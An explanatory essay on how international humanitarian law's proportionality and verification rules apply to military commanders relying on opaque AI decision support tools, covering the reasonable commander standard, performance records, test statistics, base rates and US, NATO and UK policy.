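# How a military commander can reasonably rely on an AI tool that cannot explain its output

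## The decision, the law that governs it and the tools involved

Before an attack, a military commander must estimate the harm to civilians and the military gain, and must not go ahead if the harm would be excessive relative to the gain. In some armed forces, software now supplies part of both estimates. In an invented but realistic case, the software identifies a building as an enemy command post with a confidence score of 87 per cent, and forecasts three civilian deaths if a particular bomb hits it at night. The software gives no reasons, and nobody on the commander's staff can explain how it chose the building or calculated either figure.

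The commander has to work out how to form a reasonable estimate from such a message. There is also a legal question of whether misunderstanding the tool makes the decision to attack unreasonable, even if the commander acted honestly. For example, the commander may read 87 per cent as the chance that the building is a command post, when the score measures only how closely the building resembles earlier targets.

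The software in this example is a decision support system, which gathers or analyses information, or recommends an action, for a person who decides. It is also an opaque tool, meaning that its users cannot, for whatever reason, follow how it gets from input to output. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false output from a decision support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The law therefore applies to that person's judgement.

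### The proportionality rule

The written rule comes from a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", civilian injuries or damage to civilian objects, if the total harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching one that they should expect to break this rule. Article 57(2)(b) also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

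"Incidental" harm is harm to civilians from an attack aimed at something else, so the proportionality rule applies to attacks on military objectives. No military gain can justify an attack aimed at civilians. A military objective is an object that effectively contributes to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker has a separate duty to do what is feasible to verify that the building is a military objective.

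Henderson and Reece (2018) note in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* that neither the Protocol nor any other treaty defines the rule's main terms. Lawyers interpret them using commentaries, military manuals and a small number of judgments. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* collects much of this material and reports the discussions of around 20 military, government and academic experts who met in Quebec in 2016. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) co-organised the meeting but did not adopt the experts' views.

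The words **expected** and **anticipated** both refer to forecasts, so the legality of an attack depends on what its planners could reasonably foresee, not on the outcome. An attack that kills many civilians may have been lawful if no reasonable planner would have foreseen their presence. An attack may also have been unlawful even though it killed nobody. Gisel lists twelve states, among them Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, that made declarations along these lines when they ratified the Protocol. Similarly, a commander who relies on a casualty forecast from software should be judged on whether there were good grounds for trusting it, regardless of whether it proved correct.

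An expectation is also more than a possibility. Henderson and Reece would count indirect harm, such as deaths that follow from the loss of a power supply, only where it is an expected consequence of the attack. One of the Quebec experts argued that when assessments of earlier strikes keep showing effects different from the forecasts, commanders ought to adjust their forecasts for later attacks. That argument applies whether a person or a program made the forecast.

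The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes **"concrete and direct"** to mean an advantage that is substantial and relatively close, and it disregards gains that are hardly perceptible or appear only in the long term. The British military manual excludes "some pious hope" of a better situation later. The advantage must also be military, so lower civilian morale or pressure on the enemy to negotiate does not count. Lawyers disagree about how broadly to define military advantage. The 1987 commentary limits it to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening enemy forces, whereas a later manual on air and missile warfare includes any consequence that directly helps friendly operations or hinders the enemy's.

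Whether civilian harm is **excessive** depends on how it compares with the military advantage, with no fixed ceiling on civilian deaths and no formula. Military manuals mostly illustrate this with easy cases, such as bombarding a village because of a single sniper, which is disproportionate, or striking an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field, which is proportionate. Israel's High Court of Justice gave more useful examples in 2006. It considered it proportionate to shoot at a sniper firing from a porch, even if the shot harmed a civilian nearby, but disproportionate to bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. The military gain is much the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the choice of weapon.

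States that have not ratified the Protocol, including the United States and Israel, must still obey the core of the rule, because it is also customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. The ICRC's study of customary law finds three relevant rules:

- the ban on disproportionate attacks (Rule 14);
- the duty to do everything feasible to assess beforehand whether an attack would be disproportionate (Rule 18);
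- the duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be (Rule 19).

The ban applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The United States has criticised the study's methods, including the weight it gives to non-binding resolutions, but the US Department of Defense's own manual contains the ban. Nobody seriously disputes that the ban exists, and the disagreements are about how to apply it.

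### The reasonable commander

Since the treaty gives no formula, lawyers usually assess whether a judgement is defensible by asking what a reasonable commander could have decided, meaning a competent commander acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in the Protocol's rule. It became prominent in 2000, when a committee used it in reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but *Empathy at War*, a chapter on the purpose of the standard, traces it back at least to the 1970s.

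Henderson and Reece explain that the term "reasonable military commander" describes the standard for judging a decision and does not identify who owes the duty. A staff officer who plans a strike and a pilot who carries it out owe the duty too. This matters for decision support systems because the person who works with the software is often an analyst or planner several steps away from the commander.

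The tribunal gave the standard its best-known wording in December 2003, in its trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Under that wording, an attack is disproportionate if a reasonably well-informed person who was in the attacker's position, and who made "reasonable use of the information available", would have had grounds to foresee excessive civilian casualties. The case included the shelling of a football tournament in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja. The crowd of about 200 included a significant number of soldiers and many children, and a majority of the judges held that anyone attacking such a crowd would clearly expect excessive civilian harm.

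The Galić test measures an officer against a reasonably well-informed person, so the officer's own ignorance or indifference is no excuse. But the judges place that person in the officer's actual circumstances, with the same time pressure and the same available sources. Henderson and Reece call this standard "objective but qualified".

The words about reasonable use of information probably matter most for a commander whose tool cannot explain its output. That information includes the output itself, the tool's test results, the warnings in its manual and the doubts of the analyst who passed the message on. If the file in the opening example contained a warning that the tool performs badly in dense cities, and the building was in one, a commander who read only the 87 per cent figure would not have made reasonable use of the available information.

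The standard still leaves room for honest disagreement. The ICRC's commentary allows a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and appeals to common sense and good faith, but adds that the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. The Quebec experts tested this margin on a hypothetical strike against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, that would also kill two junior commanders and about 15 civilians and damage a nearby school. One expert felt there was no straight answer, and another wondered whether this showed that the law was imprecise. Most thought the law could work while leaving practitioners some latitude. That view is in some tension with empirical research, cited in Gisel's account, which found that people with military expertise can react in radically different ways to similar scenarios.

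Some critics object to using a commander as the model. The lawyer Michael Bothe found the standard unsatisfactory unless one defines the commander "in more civilian terms". *Empathy at War* argues that the test makes evaluators take the commander's perspective, which goes beyond asking whether an act was reasonable, so it matters a good deal whose views and interests shape that perspective.

The experts in Quebec also said that a commander's lack of training might affect his or her personal criminal liability, but would not necessarily reduce the responsibility of the state or armed group that put the commander in a situation beyond his or her expertise. It seems to follow that a state cannot give an officer an opaque tool without instruction and then cite the officer's inexperience to avoid responsibility when an attack goes wrong.

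### Where software enters the targeting cycle

Commanders rarely make these judgements alone or in a single moment. The United States and NATO organise the work as a six-phase joint targeting cycle, though staffs often run several phases at once or return to an earlier one. Blanchard and Bruun use a simpler four-phase model, but the software uses they describe fit into the six-phase cycle as follows.

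| Phase | What people do | Where software can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives | Commanders set the desired end state and the aims of the operation | War-gaming and strategic warning, with only indirect influence on targets |
| 2. Target development | Analysts identify, verify and prioritise possible targets | Nominating and ranking targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners compare weapons and their likely effects | Forecasting civilian harm, suggesting munitions |
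| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander decides and allocates units | Comparing courses of action and available weapons |
| 5. Mission execution | Crews locate the target, check it again and attack | Tracking targets and sending location alerts |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts compare the results with the aims | Detecting damage, supporting reports |

In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun wrote that meaningful use of AI in setting overall objectives was more an aspiration than a reality, and that most current and near-future uses were in the later phases. The proportionality decision draws on several phases. By the time the commander weighs harm against advantage, software may already have influenced which building is on the list, which weapon the planners propose and how many deaths they predict.

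### What the different tools produce

Blanchard and Bruun divide the functions of decision support systems into describing, predicting and recommending, and one system may do all three. Sorting the tools by output is more useful to the commander, because each output bears on a different part of the legal decision.

*Target nomination* bears on whether the target is lawful at all. A nomination system may compare data on a person's movements and contacts with data on people whom analysts already suspect, and flag a close match. The match is a statistical resemblance, so the person may have done nothing hostile. Nomination tools can also increase the volume of work. Scott Sullivan's *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) cites Israeli officials who credited a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", with raising the number of targets available in Gaza from 50 a year to more than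 100 a day.

*Harm forecasting* informs the civilian side of the comparison. Before a strike, staff use a set military method to forecast civilian harm, and the result is called a collateral damage estimate. Armed forces used software to produce these estimates well before the current generation of AI. Newer tools may add to the estimate by mapping infrastructure that civilians depend on. An estimate of three deaths does not show whether that number would be excessive, and the Quebec experts treated collateral damage estimates as statistical support for one side of the assessment.

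*Target ranking* is easy to overlook because it may produce only an ordered list. The order influences which targets the staff examine and which they never reach. A high rank may also look like a finding of high military advantage, although the software may have sorted by something else, such as the strength of the match or the ease of attack.

*Text drafting* can be used in every part of the decision. Language models, which generate text from statistical patterns in their training data, can summarise intelligence or propose a plan. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help users choose a munition. Unlike a bare score, a chatbot's output can include sentences that read like reasons, but these do not necessarily describe the computation that produced the recommendation.

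A single message may combine several of these. In the opening example, one program might have nominated the building while another calculated the three deaths from population tables and blast data. An engineer could perhaps explain the calculation line by line but be unable to explain the nomination at all.

### Three sources of opacity

Opacity has several causes, and a commander can do more about some than others. Drawing on work in computer science, the Lieber Institute essay distinguishes deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a model works and how people think. Sullivan expects military targeting systems to have all three problems and considers the mismatch the hardest.

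A commander can partly overcome the secrecy around an AI tool. Sullivan expects the workings of these systems to stay classified and thinks they should. But classification mainly keeps information from the public and the enemy, and a commander who must rely on a tool has a strong claim to be told about it. The commander can request access or a briefing from someone with the right clearance. If a supplier's contract or an intelligence agency's rules prevent this, only higher authorities can remove the obstacle, but the commander can still decline to rely on the tool.

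A lack of technical training is the easiest problem to fix. The commander can take a course before the operation or add a specialist to the staff, just as commanders already rely on lawyers and artillery experts. Neither will help much if the commander waits until a strike needs approval.

Neither access nor technical training removes the problem of complexity. Many recent systems use neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple calculations and adjust the strength of the connections during training. A network can have millions or billions of these adjustable values, and one prediction can involve millions of operations. Someone with full access and a doctorate could inspect every number and still not find the kind of reason a human analyst would give. Sullivan quotes a scholar who holds that such models "are not intelligible no matter how much knowledge we possess" of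 mathematics or computing. The commander cannot change this, but can learn how often the tool has been right, on what kinds of target and in what conditions.

Sullivan doubts that this is enough. He argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to the nomination and how the system weighed it. These are separate problems, because a tool can display the photographs and intercepted messages behind a nomination even if nobody can trace how the network weighed them. If the commander cannot see that material, the cause is secrecy or poor design. Sullivan's objection is strongest when the tool provides a score without any evidence, as it did in the opening example.

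Sullivan also questions whether armed forces must accept so much complexity. He notes that opaque models may or may not outperform more explainable ones, although developers often assume that more accurate models are harder to explain. If an explainable tool would do the job equally well, the armed force can avoid the problem by buying that tool, but the commander who receives the message has usually had no part in the purchase.

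## What a commander must know about a tool before relying on it

The commander in the opening example has a score of 87 per cent and a forecast of three deaths, but no reasons for either. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what would make it reasonable to rely on such a message. Some think the commander needs an explanation of how the tool reached its output. Others think a good performance record can be enough. Such a record documents the tool's results in tests and past use, and the conditions in which it achieved them.

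People dispute what a commander must know before an AI tool's output can justify an expectation. No treaty rule settles this, because Additional Protocol I does not mention software or explanations.

### The argument for explanations

Kwik and Van Engers (2021) conclude in *Algorithmic fog of war* that a state may be unable to use a fully opaque weapon without breaking the law of armed conflict, because the proportionality rule depends on forecasts. A commander can forecast where an artillery shell will land from the wind, the visibility and the distance. A weapon run by a neural network may also respond to how many people and vehicles are nearby, whether they are hostile, and what the enemy is doing to confuse it. Commanders who do not know how these factors affect the weapon will struggle to foresee what it will do.

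Opacity also weakens the testing that should happen before a tool is used. Developers can count an opaque system's right answers, but they cannot easily tell whether it learned what they intended or learned something else and did well by luck. After a bad strike, investigators who cannot find the cause will have trouble correcting it or deciding who was at fault.

A commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation". Developers can provide much of this in advance by studying how changes in the input alter the output and by passing on the weaknesses they find. Kwik and Van Engers reject the demand that the tool justify each output. They think interpreting an algorithm when lives are at stake would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient, and few commanders could do it. The conclusion about illegality applies to systems that offer no interpretability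 at all.

Their article is about robots, machines that act physically on the world, and excludes digital systems that support or replace tactical decisions. The argument applies only partly to those systems, because a person can still reject the output of a decision support system. When a weapon acts by itself, an unforeseen output is an unforeseen attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of an opaque program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert.

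That check works only when staff can observe what the tool describes. They may be able to compare a nominated building with photographs, but they cannot use photographs to check a forecast that a bomb will kill three people. If the commander simply adopts the forecast, the commander's expectation of deaths is no more reliable than the tool. The commander then has to foresee how wrong the tool's outputs are likely to be in the present conditions, which is still a problem of foreseeability, though a different one from predicting a robot's movements.

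The worry about investigations applies less to decision-support software. Kwik and Van Engers point out that some weapons destroy themselves on impact, along with the evidence. Planning software is still intact after the strike, so an armed force that has saved the inputs and the software version can run the calculation again.

In the Lieber Institute essay, Sullivan thinks two official standards are difficult to meet for commanders who do not know the basis of a tool's output. The US naval handbook calls for an "honest determination" of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, based on all the relevant facts available. Canada requires an "honest and reasonable expectation" that an attack will make a relevant contribution. Sullivan adds that people who exercise power, such as police officers who make arrests and judges who decide cases, are generally expected by law to give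 reasons.

A commander who sincerely believes the tool's output holds an honest belief, however little he or she knows about the tool, but a reasonable belief needs grounds. Those grounds can include an explanation or a long history of correct answers. The official wording therefore supports the view that a score alone is not enough, but it does not show that the commander must know how the tool works internally.

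Sullivan's case is stronger when a tool weighs civilian harm against military advantage by itself. A tester can check whether a building was a command post, but there is no agreed answer to how many civilian deaths destroying one would justify, so a tool meant to answer that question cannot build up a performance record in the ordinary sense.

### The argument from performance

Commanders already depend on sources whose workings they cannot inspect. An officer may act on a thermal image without understanding the camera's electronics, on a tip without knowing the informant's motives, or on an engineer's opinion about a bridge without being able to follow the calculation. If this is reasonable because the source has proved reliable, there seems to be little reason to hold software to a different standard.

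Wood (2026) writes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that "humans are fundamentally opaque" and that people trust each other without being able to see into one another's minds. He compares users of opaque systems to dog handlers. A handler cannot trace what goes on in the dog's head but learns, from training and long acquaintance, what the dog does well and when it might misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

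Wood also distinguishes between different meanings of trust. A system is capable if it can do a task, and reliable if it does so every time and in varied conditions. Repeated testing can establish both without revealing how the system works. But a good record at one task is no evidence about another. For example, a system might find enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of the civilians standing beside them.

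Courts have sometimes judged a tool by its performance without requiring an explanation of how it works. Kwik and Van Engers mention the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the Yugoslavia tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. The tribunal considered how widely the rockets scattered, and no one had to explain why each rocket landed where it did. American police law offers an even closer parallel to Wood's dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug-detection dog's good results in certification or training can give the police sufficient reason to trust its alert, although a defendant may challenge those results.

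A roadside search has much lower stakes than an air strike, and it usually shows within minutes whether the dog was right. Commanders often get no such feedback. If nobody inspects the ruins, the staff may never learn whether the building was a command post. An officer who has approved 50 nominations may have become used to agreeing with the tool without learning when it fails. Wood partly accepts this, saying that familiarity does not lead directly to good predictions and that users also need some technical knowledge.

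The comparison with human sources is also weak because an officer can question an informant but not a score. Asking when the informant last saw soldiers at the building may reveal that the information is three weeks old. The tool also differs from a working dog in that its supplier can replace the software overnight under the same name.

Those who favour records can reply that explanations have problems too. Wood notes that systems designed to explain themselves can remain just as opaque in practice, and he thinks a wrong or misleading explanation may damage trust more than no explanation. Only experiments can show how much explanations help people catch errors.

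Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can use up, so they would let a commander delegate a task to an opaque system to avoid running out of judgement before the important decisions are over. Even then, a commander should not use the system without a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. A commander whose understanding is limited should tightly restrict where and when the system operates.

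Under this rule, an overloaded commander has the strongest reason to use the tool but is the least able to check its output. The rule would probably work better if commanders chose and restricted their tools before the operation, while they still had time to study them.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Kwik and Van Engers do not ask for explanations during an attack, and Wood and Rebera still expect the commander to know what mistakes the tool is likely to make. The tool's record cannot show whether it is wrong about a particular building. It may be right about nine command posts in ten and wrong about this one because the headquarters moved last week. A map of the neural network would not reveal the move either. The commander needs recent evidence about the building itself, and can use the record to decide how much weight to give the tool's output alongside that evidence.

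### What a usable record contains

A single accuracy figure is not much help, because the commander is not attacking an average target. A usable record would include at least the following:

- error rates for each type of object and terrain, with separate figures for military objects that the tool missed and civilian objects that it wrongly flagged;
- the test conditions, including weather, season, sensors and whether civilians were present;
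- the age of the data, both in training and in current use, since population tables from before an evacuation can ruin a casualty forecast;
- the software version that the testers examined, and the version now running;
- known failures, the circumstances in which they happened and any corrections;
- how well human analysts did on the same cases.

Early tests of Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, show why a commander needs to know a tool's accuracy in the conditions where it will be used. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. An officer who knew only the 60 per cent figure would have expected twice the accuracy the tool delivered in snow. These results come from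 early versions and should not be taken as a rating of the current system, which is a good reason to put a date and version number on every figure.

The record should also show how the testers knew the right answers. In a controlled test, they can know because they placed the vehicles themselves. Results from real operations are less certain and can be circular. If an analyst writes "command post destroyed" after a strike because the tool had identified a command post, the analyst may have recorded an error as a success. Fifty entries checked against an independent source would be worth more than a thousand like that.

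### How much a clean test proves

A tool can pass every trial in a test and still make errors later. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of no errors in 60 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^60, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.9 per cent. Testers who see no errors in 60 trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough estimate of this upper limit.

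| Independent trials without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | about 14 per cent |
| 60 | about 5 per cent |
| 300 | about 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | about 0.1 per cent |

Whether a 1 per cent error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often the force uses the tool. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, a 1 per cent error rate would mean about ten wrong targets a day.

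The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often not true of military tests. Sixty photographs of the same three barracks on one morning are closer to three trials than to 60. The total may also include few of the cases that matter. If only 20 of the 300 trials involved command posts in dense cities, the figure for the building in the opening example is 14 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

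Testers can check whether a tool is consistent without understanding its network. They can run it again on the same picture, though a repeat run does not count as an independent trial. They can also crop or rotate the picture, or reword a request, in ways that should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the tool is inconsistent in a way that an accuracy score from single tries might not show.

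### Why changed conditions void the record

The figures in the table apply only to cases like those in the test. Three hundred successes in a desert put no statistical limit on the error rate in a snowy city, because the testers took no sample there. The tool may do just as well in the city, but a commander who assumed so would be guessing.

The reason is that a neural network learns patterns that separated the examples in its training data, and some of these hold only in conditions like those in the data. A network that learned to recognise tanks against sand may have relied partly on the contrast between the vehicle and the ground, which snow would change. Nobody can inspect the patterns, so nobody can say in advance which changes will matter. Opacity weakens the argument from performance most here, because an engineer who understood the tool could sometimes work out that a change was harmless.

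An enemy who suspects what a tool looks for can try to mislead it by building decoys, moving his headquarters into an ordinary house or changing his pattern of radio use. Civilians also behave differently in war. People fleeing a bombardment may travel in convoys, crowd into a few buildings and switch their phones on and off at odd hours, and a tool trained on peacetime life could misread this.

A new software version needs a new test record, or at least enough repeated tests to show that the old results still hold. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may retrain systems so often that a full review is out of date before anyone finishes it. A change in how people use the tool can matter as much. If analysts had 20 minutes to examine each nomination in testing but have only two in the operation, the test results for the tool and its users together no longer apply.

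A record that is void in a new area can still be a reason to test the tool there. Staff might run it on 60 places already identified by other means, such as known barracks, schools and warehouses. If it made no errors, that would support an upper limit of about 5 per cent on its error rate for that mix of places. Several errors would be a reason to stop using it in that area. Until somebody runs this test, the commander should treat an output as a lead for the staff to investigate and disregard the percentage attached to it.

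### Who needs to know what

No single person can hold all this knowledge, and Wood and Rebera accept that hardly any commander will know as much about a system as its developers. A sensible division would be something like this:

| Who | What they need to know |
| --- | --- |
| Commander | What the output means, which failures are serious, and whether present conditions match the tests |
| Staff | What data went in, how old it is, which version is running, and what other sources show |
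| Legal adviser | Which legal question the output bears on, and what restrictions apply to the tool |
| Tester | Error rates by object and condition, how certain they are, and what nobody has tested |
| State | Whether the tool is fit for purchase and use, who may use it, and when to withdraw it |

The information a commander needs about a tool can fit on one page, but the commander must have it before the decision. Kwik and Van Engers describe a case in which such information did not reach the users. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A later review found that a main cause was the failure to look carefully enough for the system's weaknesses during design. The operators therefore did not know about these weaknesses and could not guard against them.

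Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and Kwik and Van Engers suggest that reviewers can approve a system with conditions. It is debatable whether this duty covers software that only gives advice, but a state can still review such software and attach conditions to its use. A restriction such as "not for use in cities" or "not with images more than 48 hours old" gives a commander most of the benefit of the tests, even if the commander has no training in statistics.

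Wood and Rebera argue that senior commanders should also know which subordinates have the judgement to use an opaque system, and should take the decision away from those who do not. A tool that does the work of several planners may also remove the person who would have noticed a mistake. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, says in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning brings together many specialists, with checks and balances built in.

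### What official policies require

Official policies call for understanding, testing and training, but none of those discussed here clearly entitles a commander to an explanation of a particular output. NATO's first AI strategy came closest. According to the Lieber Institute essay, it made "Explainability and Traceability" a principle and required AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" does not specify how understandable or transparent they must be. NATO's revised strategy kept the principle but set no goals for achieving it.

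The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding document that the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023, calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, but does not mention explainability. Sullivan objects that this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. But the declaration also asks states to train users to understand what a system can and cannot do, which is close to what Kwik and Van Engers want for commanders.

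British policy deals with opacity more directly. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) makes "understanding" one of its principles, with the level required depending on a person's role. It accepts that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully, but requires the ministry to be able to audit the systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy the people responsible for them. That would allow an opaque tool with a good record, if someone had properly checked the record.

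The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, since an old record may not fit the changed system. But the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a program that drafts a target list or a strike plan can fall outside it.

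Congress has considered closing this gap in the annual defence bill for 2027. Section 1524 of the House version would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes committee wording that explicitly includes operational planning, target development and weaponeering (choosing weapons for a target). The revised policy would have to cover auditability, testing, training and human intervention.

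Section 1647 of the Senate version instead sets requirements in the bill itself for autonomous weapons and for AI used in targeting. Just Security reports that it would require tests in realistic operational environments, a repository of incidents, and training in how to question or override an output. Commanders and operators would have to "understand the operational context of the weapon system", which fits a weapon better than a program that ranks buildings. A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow certain waivers for autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. This is one of the few numerical tests proposed, but a weapon could match the operators' average error rate and still make more errors involving civilian objects.

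None of this was law in early December 2026. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate still had only the text approved in committee. The 8 December draft of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a section on a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Negotiators can change or drop provisions at that stage, so the sections on AI in targeting may not survive as either chamber proposed them.

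## Verifying that an AI-nominated target is a military objective

A commander should weigh civilian deaths against military advantage only after the staff have checked what the building is. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. If the supposed command post in the opening example is really an apartment block, destroying it brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

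A wrong identification would probably make the forecast of three deaths wrong as well. A forecast for a command post counts civilians in the surrounding area and treats the people inside as soldiers. If those people are families, the real toll could be many times higher. A low forecast is therefore no reason to check the target less carefully.

### The duty to verify

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, planners and commanders must "do everything feasible to verify" that each target is a military objective, and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. Even after the commander approves the strike, an attacker must cancel or suspend it under Article 57(2)(b) if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

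What is feasible depends on the situation. Algeria declared that feasible measures are those that the circumstances, information and means at the time allow, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A force with an idle drone nearby would have to do more to verify a target than a force with only binoculars.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it at the time must offer a definite military advantage. Schmitt (2026) notes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure must meet both conditions before it can be lawfully targeted.

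A nomination tool usually provides evidence only about an object's contribution to military action. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that people often neglect the military advantage of attacking it. Their example is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, although destroying it might have no meaningful effect on the enemy's operations. Even if a tool correctly identifies the bridge and the troops, the bridge might not be a lawful target.

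Timing matters for both conditions. A house that served as a headquarters last month is not in military use if the staff have left. It could still qualify if the enemy plans to return, because "purpose" covers intended future use, but the attacker needs more evidence of that plan than an old photograph of officers at the door.

### How much doubt the law allows

Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. This second presumption would cover a large share of the buildings in most cities. Schmitt and Schauss think doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object.

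The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules, although the delegates who drafted it debated the point in the 1970s. Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of the articles, which would forbid an attack if there were any doubt, because it conflicts with how states have long behaved. The ICRC's 1987 commentary offers a middle position, under which even slight doubt obliges planners to ask for more information.

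Until July 2023, the United States denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. Its law of war manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's Articles of War blog, Michael Schmitt welcomed the change but acknowledged that the word "presumption" might make some forces overcautious. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, also writing in Articles of War, called the word a misnomer.

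Armed forces and courts describe the required certainty in different ways:

- The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.
- US rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate.
- A 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty", which was stricter than the law.
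- The Galić judgment forbids attacking a person when it is not reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

Much of the academic disagreement is about whether a valuable target can make up for weak evidence. Schmitt thinks it can, to some extent. He sees no fixed threshold of certainty and thinks a commander may accept more uncertainty as the target's value rises. He also thinks the commander should discount that value for the chance that the identification is wrong, and should be more careful when a mistake would kill many civilians.

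Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that a soldier must reasonably believe a person is a combatant before deliberately killing them, whatever the military gain. As Schmitt and Schauss describe the proposal, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies. Reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader when there is no time to learn more, while attacking a minor administrator would require near certainty. Haque wrote about people, but a similar minimum would make sense for buildings.

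Schmitt and Schauss also describe a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn, who borrows from American rules on police searches. Corn would require relatively little information to attack a conventional army's tanks and soldiers, more for objects normally in civilian use, and still more for civilians suspected of taking part in the fighting.

A sliding scale, which accepts weaker evidence for more valuable targets, is risky when the tool supplies both the identification and the value. If the software labels a building "senior command post", the label seems to justify acting on weaker evidence, although the evidence for the label may itself be weak. A fixed minimum standard of evidence prevents this. All sides agree on at least a low minimum, because even the older US manual forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". A score alone, from a tool with no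 known track record, is arguably not much better than speculation.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 buildings in a city, 200 of which are in military use. It flags 180 of the military buildings (90 per cent) and 98 of the 9,800 civilian ones (1 per cent). The staff therefore receive 278 flags, and 35 per cent of them are on civilian buildings, even though the tool wrongly flags only one civilian building in a hundred.

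The cause is the base rate, which is the proportion of the buildings examined that are in military use. Civilian buildings outnumber military ones by 49 to one here, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If only 50 of the 10,000 buildings were in military use, the same tool would flag 45 of them and about 100 civilian buildings, and only 31 per cent of its flags would be correct.

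The base rate can fall during a campaign as the attacker destroys military sites and the enemy abandons others. The tool's flags then become less reliable even if the software hasn't changed. A test can hide this problem if military buildings make up a larger share of the test set than of the area where the tool is used. If testers showed the same tool 100 military and 100 civilian buildings, it would flag 90 of the first group and one of the second, and about 99 per cent of its flags would be right.

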